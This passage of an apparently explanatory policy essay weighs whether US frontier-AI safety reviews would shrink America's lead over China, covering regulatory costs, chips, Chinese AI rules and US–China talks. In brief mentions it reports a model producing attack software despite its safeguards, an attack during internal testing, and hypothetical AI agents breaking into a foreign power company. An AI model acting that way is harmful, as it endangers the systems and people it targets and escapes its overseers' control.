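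The delay would count only once if engineers kept working on the next model during the review. The lead in released models would drop from six months to 4.5 and stay there.

By contrast, if a rule made American research 10% slower, American developers would make only 10.8 months of progress in a year. The lead would shrink by 1.2 months every year and be gone after five years.

| Time since the rule began | Lead with no rule (months) | Lead with a 45-day review (months) | Lead if research is 10% slower (months) |
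|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 1 year | 6 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| 2 years | 6 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| 3 years | 6 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| 5 years | 6 | 4.5 | 0 |

The review reduces the lead more than the slowdown does for the first 15 months, but less after that. A politician who cares only about next year might therefore prefer the slowdown, even though it does much more damage in the long run. A rule that slows research by a share s shortens the lead by 12s months a year, so a 1% slowdown would take 50 years to use up a six-month lead.

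The kind of rule therefore matters more than whether there is one. Requiring incident reports would hardly slow research, but requiring permission before each large training run could slow it a great deal, as could the speed limit Amodei proposed in November.

A review can also slow research if it applies to a company's own use of a model. AI systems now do much of the work of building their successors, so engineers who had to wait 45 days to use a new model would lose some of its help. In the worst case, a company that builds a new model every 180 days could do nothing useful while it waited. Each cycle would then take 225 days, research would run at 80% of its old speed, and the six-month lead would last two and a half years. To protect the lead, a legislator could apply the waiting period only to public release, but officials would then be unable to stop accidents like the attack on Hugging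 Face, which happened during internal testing.

The example may exaggerate the loss, because it assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. Developers usually extract them by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. They can't distil a model they can't access, so delaying an American release by 45 days would also delay the copying. If Chinese developers depended entirely on copying, the gap between each American release and its Chinese imitation wouldn't change. They plainly don't depend on it entirely, and scaling01 notes that nobody outside those developers knows how much distillation has helped them.

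### What other regulations have cost

Opponents of AI regulation can cite good evidence that rules reduce innovation. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen studied French companies, which face many additional labour rules once they have 50 employees. Companies just below the threshold were noticeably less likely to innovate, since growing would bring them under the rules. They estimated that the rules acted like a small tax on profits and lowered innovation across the French economy by just over 5%.

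If an American law slowed frontier research by 5%, a six-month lead would last ten years. But there are reasons to expect a smaller effect. Some of the French loss came from companies that stayed small to avoid the rules, and a company can't compete at the frontier while keeping its revenue below $500 million. The French loss was also mostly in minor improvements, and the rules seemed to do little harm to radical inventions.

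Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, had larger effects when it came into force in 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel examined about four million apps in Google's store and estimated that the law drove out about a third of them and halved the arrival of new ones. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer and colleagues compared European companies with similar American ones and found that two years later the Europeans stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing.

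The European studies are a reason to worry about what would happen if Congress regulated every business that uses AI, but they are a weaker guide to the effects of the frontier AI laws in California and New York. The privacy law applied to almost every business that handled personal data, including app makers with one or two employees, and it restricted something they used every day. The state laws put their heavier duties on a handful of large companies and don't restrict the data or computing power those companies use.

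Official estimates of the cost of complying with AI rules are modest, but they come from people who wanted the rules. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that a company supplying a high-risk system worth €170,000, such as software for screening job applicants, would spend €6,000 to €7,000 to meet the requirements. Checking that the system complied would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. The total is 5% to 9% of the system's value, which could matter to a small supplier.

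For a frontier developer, the main cost would be staff. If a law required 20 extra people at $400,000 each, the salary Karpf saw Anthropic advertise, they would cost $8 million a year. That is 1.6% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and a much smaller share for the leading developers. The loss of skilled people's time may matter more than the money. If all 20 would otherwise have been among the company's 1,000 researchers, research would slow by 2% at most, and the lead would shrink by about a week a year.

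A loss of a week a year is small enough that other policies could easily outweigh it. It would still matter, and it would grow if several states required different reports on the same model.

### Chips, electricity and researchers

Between 2023 and the end of 2025, the American lead over China varied from four to 14 months, although no American statute on frontier AI was in force. Something other than such a statute must have caused those changes, and computing power is probably the most important cause. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* calls it "the most important ingredient" of frontier models and says that democracies have a substantial lead in it, partly because of American controls on chip exports.

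Followers can make up some of the difference by copying ideas. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how companies with less computing power often reproduce an advance within months, sometimes with several times less computation. But according to the article, this probably could not make up for a tenfold difference in computing power. Even a company that understood a new model on the day it came out would need perhaps three months to train its own version, while the leaders kept advancing.

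A change in chip policy could easily affect the lead more than a safety law. The lead depends on the difference in speed between the two countries, so if more chips let Chinese developers work 10% faster, the United States would lose 1.2 months of lead a year, the same as if its own research slowed by 10%. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China. His supporters argue that such sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Whether or not they are right, a government that accepts this risk to the lead can't consistently cite the lead as a reason to reject a small reporting requirement.

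China is also trying to make its own chips. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, found that Chinese hardware was closing the gap on several measures but still faced major bottlenecks. They were answering Jensen Huang, who had said China was "right behind us" and whose company, Nvidia, wanted permission to sell chips there.

China's clearest advantage is its electricity supply. The country generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and adds capacity much faster. This helps less while Chinese developers are short of chips, but it could become decisive if chips stopped being scarce. A two-year wait for a grid connection delays an American company far more than a 45-day safety review, although the company can rent computing power elsewhere while it waits to be connected.

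The United States also depends on researchers from China. In a study by the think tank MacroPolo of papers at a leading AI conference in 2022, 38% of the top researchers working at American institutions had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. If visa rules or a hostile atmosphere sent even a modest share of the researchers from China home, American research would slow and Chinese research would speed up.

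However, the United States has much more private investment in AI than China, $285.9 billion according to the Stanford index figure cited by Caixin Global. A well-funded industry can hire compliance staff more easily than it can replace missing chips, power or researchers. This is another reason to expect that rules that only cost money would do little damage to the American lead.

### What China requires of its developers

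China regulated AI services before the United States did. Since March 2022, companies have had to file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, details of recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion. The Interim Measures for generative AI followed in August 2023. They require generative AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", and a company must pass a security assessment before releasing one that could shape public opinion.

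| Chinese rule | Main requirement | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing (March 2022) | Companies tell the regulator how algorithms that can influence opinion work | Whether a model has dangerous abilities |
| Generative AI measures (August 2023) | Companies assess security and control content before offering a service to the public | Research, and models that companies don't offer to the public in China |
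| Content labelling (September 2025) | Companies add visible labels and hidden markers to AI-generated material | What a model can help someone do |
| Draft export controls (October 2026) | Companies need clearance to transfer certain AI technology abroad | Foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites and apps |

These rules have delayed products. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but didn't open it to the general public until 31 August, after the regulator had approved it. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 generative AI services. Chinese developers stayed within 14 months of the American frontier throughout this period, and were much closer for most of it. They might have done better without the rules, but China evidently believed it could check products before release and still compete with the United States.

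The assessments check mostly for forbidden or harmful content. A technical standard of February 2024 listed 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and breach of copyright. A company had to prepare at least 2,000 test questions and show that at least 90% of the sampled answers were acceptable. None of the 31 risks concerned a model's ability to help make a biological weapon or to escape its developer's control.

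A model can pass such an assessment and still be dangerous. Kimi K3 tried to write attack software when the British and American testers asked it to, and its safeguards didn't stop it. Moonshot then published the model's weights for anyone to download. One contributor to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* wrote that the Chinese government "does not seem to monitor model releases for cyber or bio capabilities".

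China has safety rules, but they do not regulate the dangers Amodei worries about. Some Americans are wrong about the first point and others about the second. Chinese developers face more control than American ones over their products' output, and probably less pressure to test for catastrophic abilities.

The regulator enforces its content rules. Mills (2026) reports in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* that it penalized several apps, including the video editor Jianying, for breaking the labelling rules. In September, the regulator published the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers AI agents and open models. Earlier versions were guidance for companies and carried no penalties of their own.

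China may soon tighten its AI rules. Officials are preparing safety standards that would apply from development to deployment and address the possibility that AI escapes human control, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026). They haven't published a timetable. If the standards become binding, they could slow Chinese research as well as products, and American legislators would have less reason to fear regulating alone.

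China's draft export controls are meant to keep technology in the country, but they could also slow the spread of Chinese models. They list 23 technologies, including large language models and AI agents. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that foreigners could still use a Chinese model online, but a company would face more oversight if it let them run the model on their own servers. Within days of the proposal, DeepSeek and MiniMax completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad, so Beijing has not blocked either practice.

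Beijing's hardest decision will be whether to restrict the release of a Chinese model as good at hacking as Mythos. Three of ChinaTalk's contributors put the chance that such a model would come out with little official interference at 20%, 35% and 45%. All three thought some form of restricted release was at least as likely. These are informed guesses, but they suggest that China might impose its own delay on the kind of model for which an American review would matter most.

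### Chinese views and the Trump–Xi meeting

In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an article on AI in an official magazine. He praised the technology's benefits and called on the government to "accelerate the promulgation of special laws and regulations" on AI research, development, use and supervision. Hengesbaugh argues in *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests* that a one-party state has its own reasons to fear AI it can't control. An agent that broke into a Chinese ministry could get its developer into serious trouble.

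Hengesbaugh, an American lawyer, concludes that competition with China shouldn't stop the United States from protecting itself. Chen's article supports that conclusion only in part. It shows that a security minister wants tighter control at home, but he didn't offer to slow Chinese research. The crimes he singled out were data theft and spreading harmful information, both of which China already punishes.

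Chinese commentary on the American debate has mostly been suspicious. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst whom Qi interviewed, expected no company to really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Amodei had given him some grounds for this, since his essay proposed that both countries be careful but also asked for tighter controls on chip exports to keep China behind. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Foreign Ministry, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper good governance of AI.

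Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington on 25 September, four days before the White House accord. They agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). They also agreed to a regular dialogue, which would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). In its account of the talks, China added that the two sides could jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026).

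An incident channel between the United States and China could be very useful and would not slow AI development in either country. If AI agents that an American company was testing broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might take it for an attack by the American government, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation.

But the meeting produced no limit on development. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said there were "no specific new AI developments". Trump said he intended to leave AI regulation "exactly where it is", while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Opponents of a moratorium are right that China hasn't promised to match one, but the United States didn't offer one, so the meeting is poor evidence of how China would respond to an offer.

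### When even a small loss might matter

The best argument that a month and a half is too much to give up, even if all these figures are right, is that a month of lead may soon be worth far more than it is today. Suppose AI systems become able to make research four times as fast, and American developers build such systems six months before Chinese ones. In those six months the Americans would make as much progress as they used to make in two years. If a law cut their lead to 4.5 months, they would make only 18 months' worth. scaling01 argues that whoever controls AI systems that program better than any human will have a gigantic strategic advantage, and a country that gained one might be able to keep it.

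The lead may also be shorter than six months. Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on one index, so a 45-day review could erase the entire visible lead. Nobody can tell in advance which month will be decisive, so a cautious government might refuse to give up any.

This argument is strong against rules that slow research. It is much weaker against a review before public release, because the faster research would happen inside the companies, which could keep using their new models during the review. They would reach the critical level as soon as they would without a review. The review would still delay outside businesses that wanted to use the model to repair their own software, but officials could reduce that delay by giving them early access.

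Faster research also increases the danger from the leader's own models. If two years of progress happened in six months, developers would have a quarter of the usual time to check whether each new model was safe. Anyone who thinks the lead matters most during such a period should also expect accidents to be most likely then.

The argument that no delay is tolerable also counts against self-regulation, because it would rule out OpenAI's voluntary pauses of 2026.

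Congress could design a review that addresses much of this concern. It could make the review shorter for models that are only slightly better than earlier ones, end it automatically if officials missed the deadline, and waive it when a foreign company had already released a model with the same abilities. American companies would then wait only when their models had abilities that nobody else could offer.
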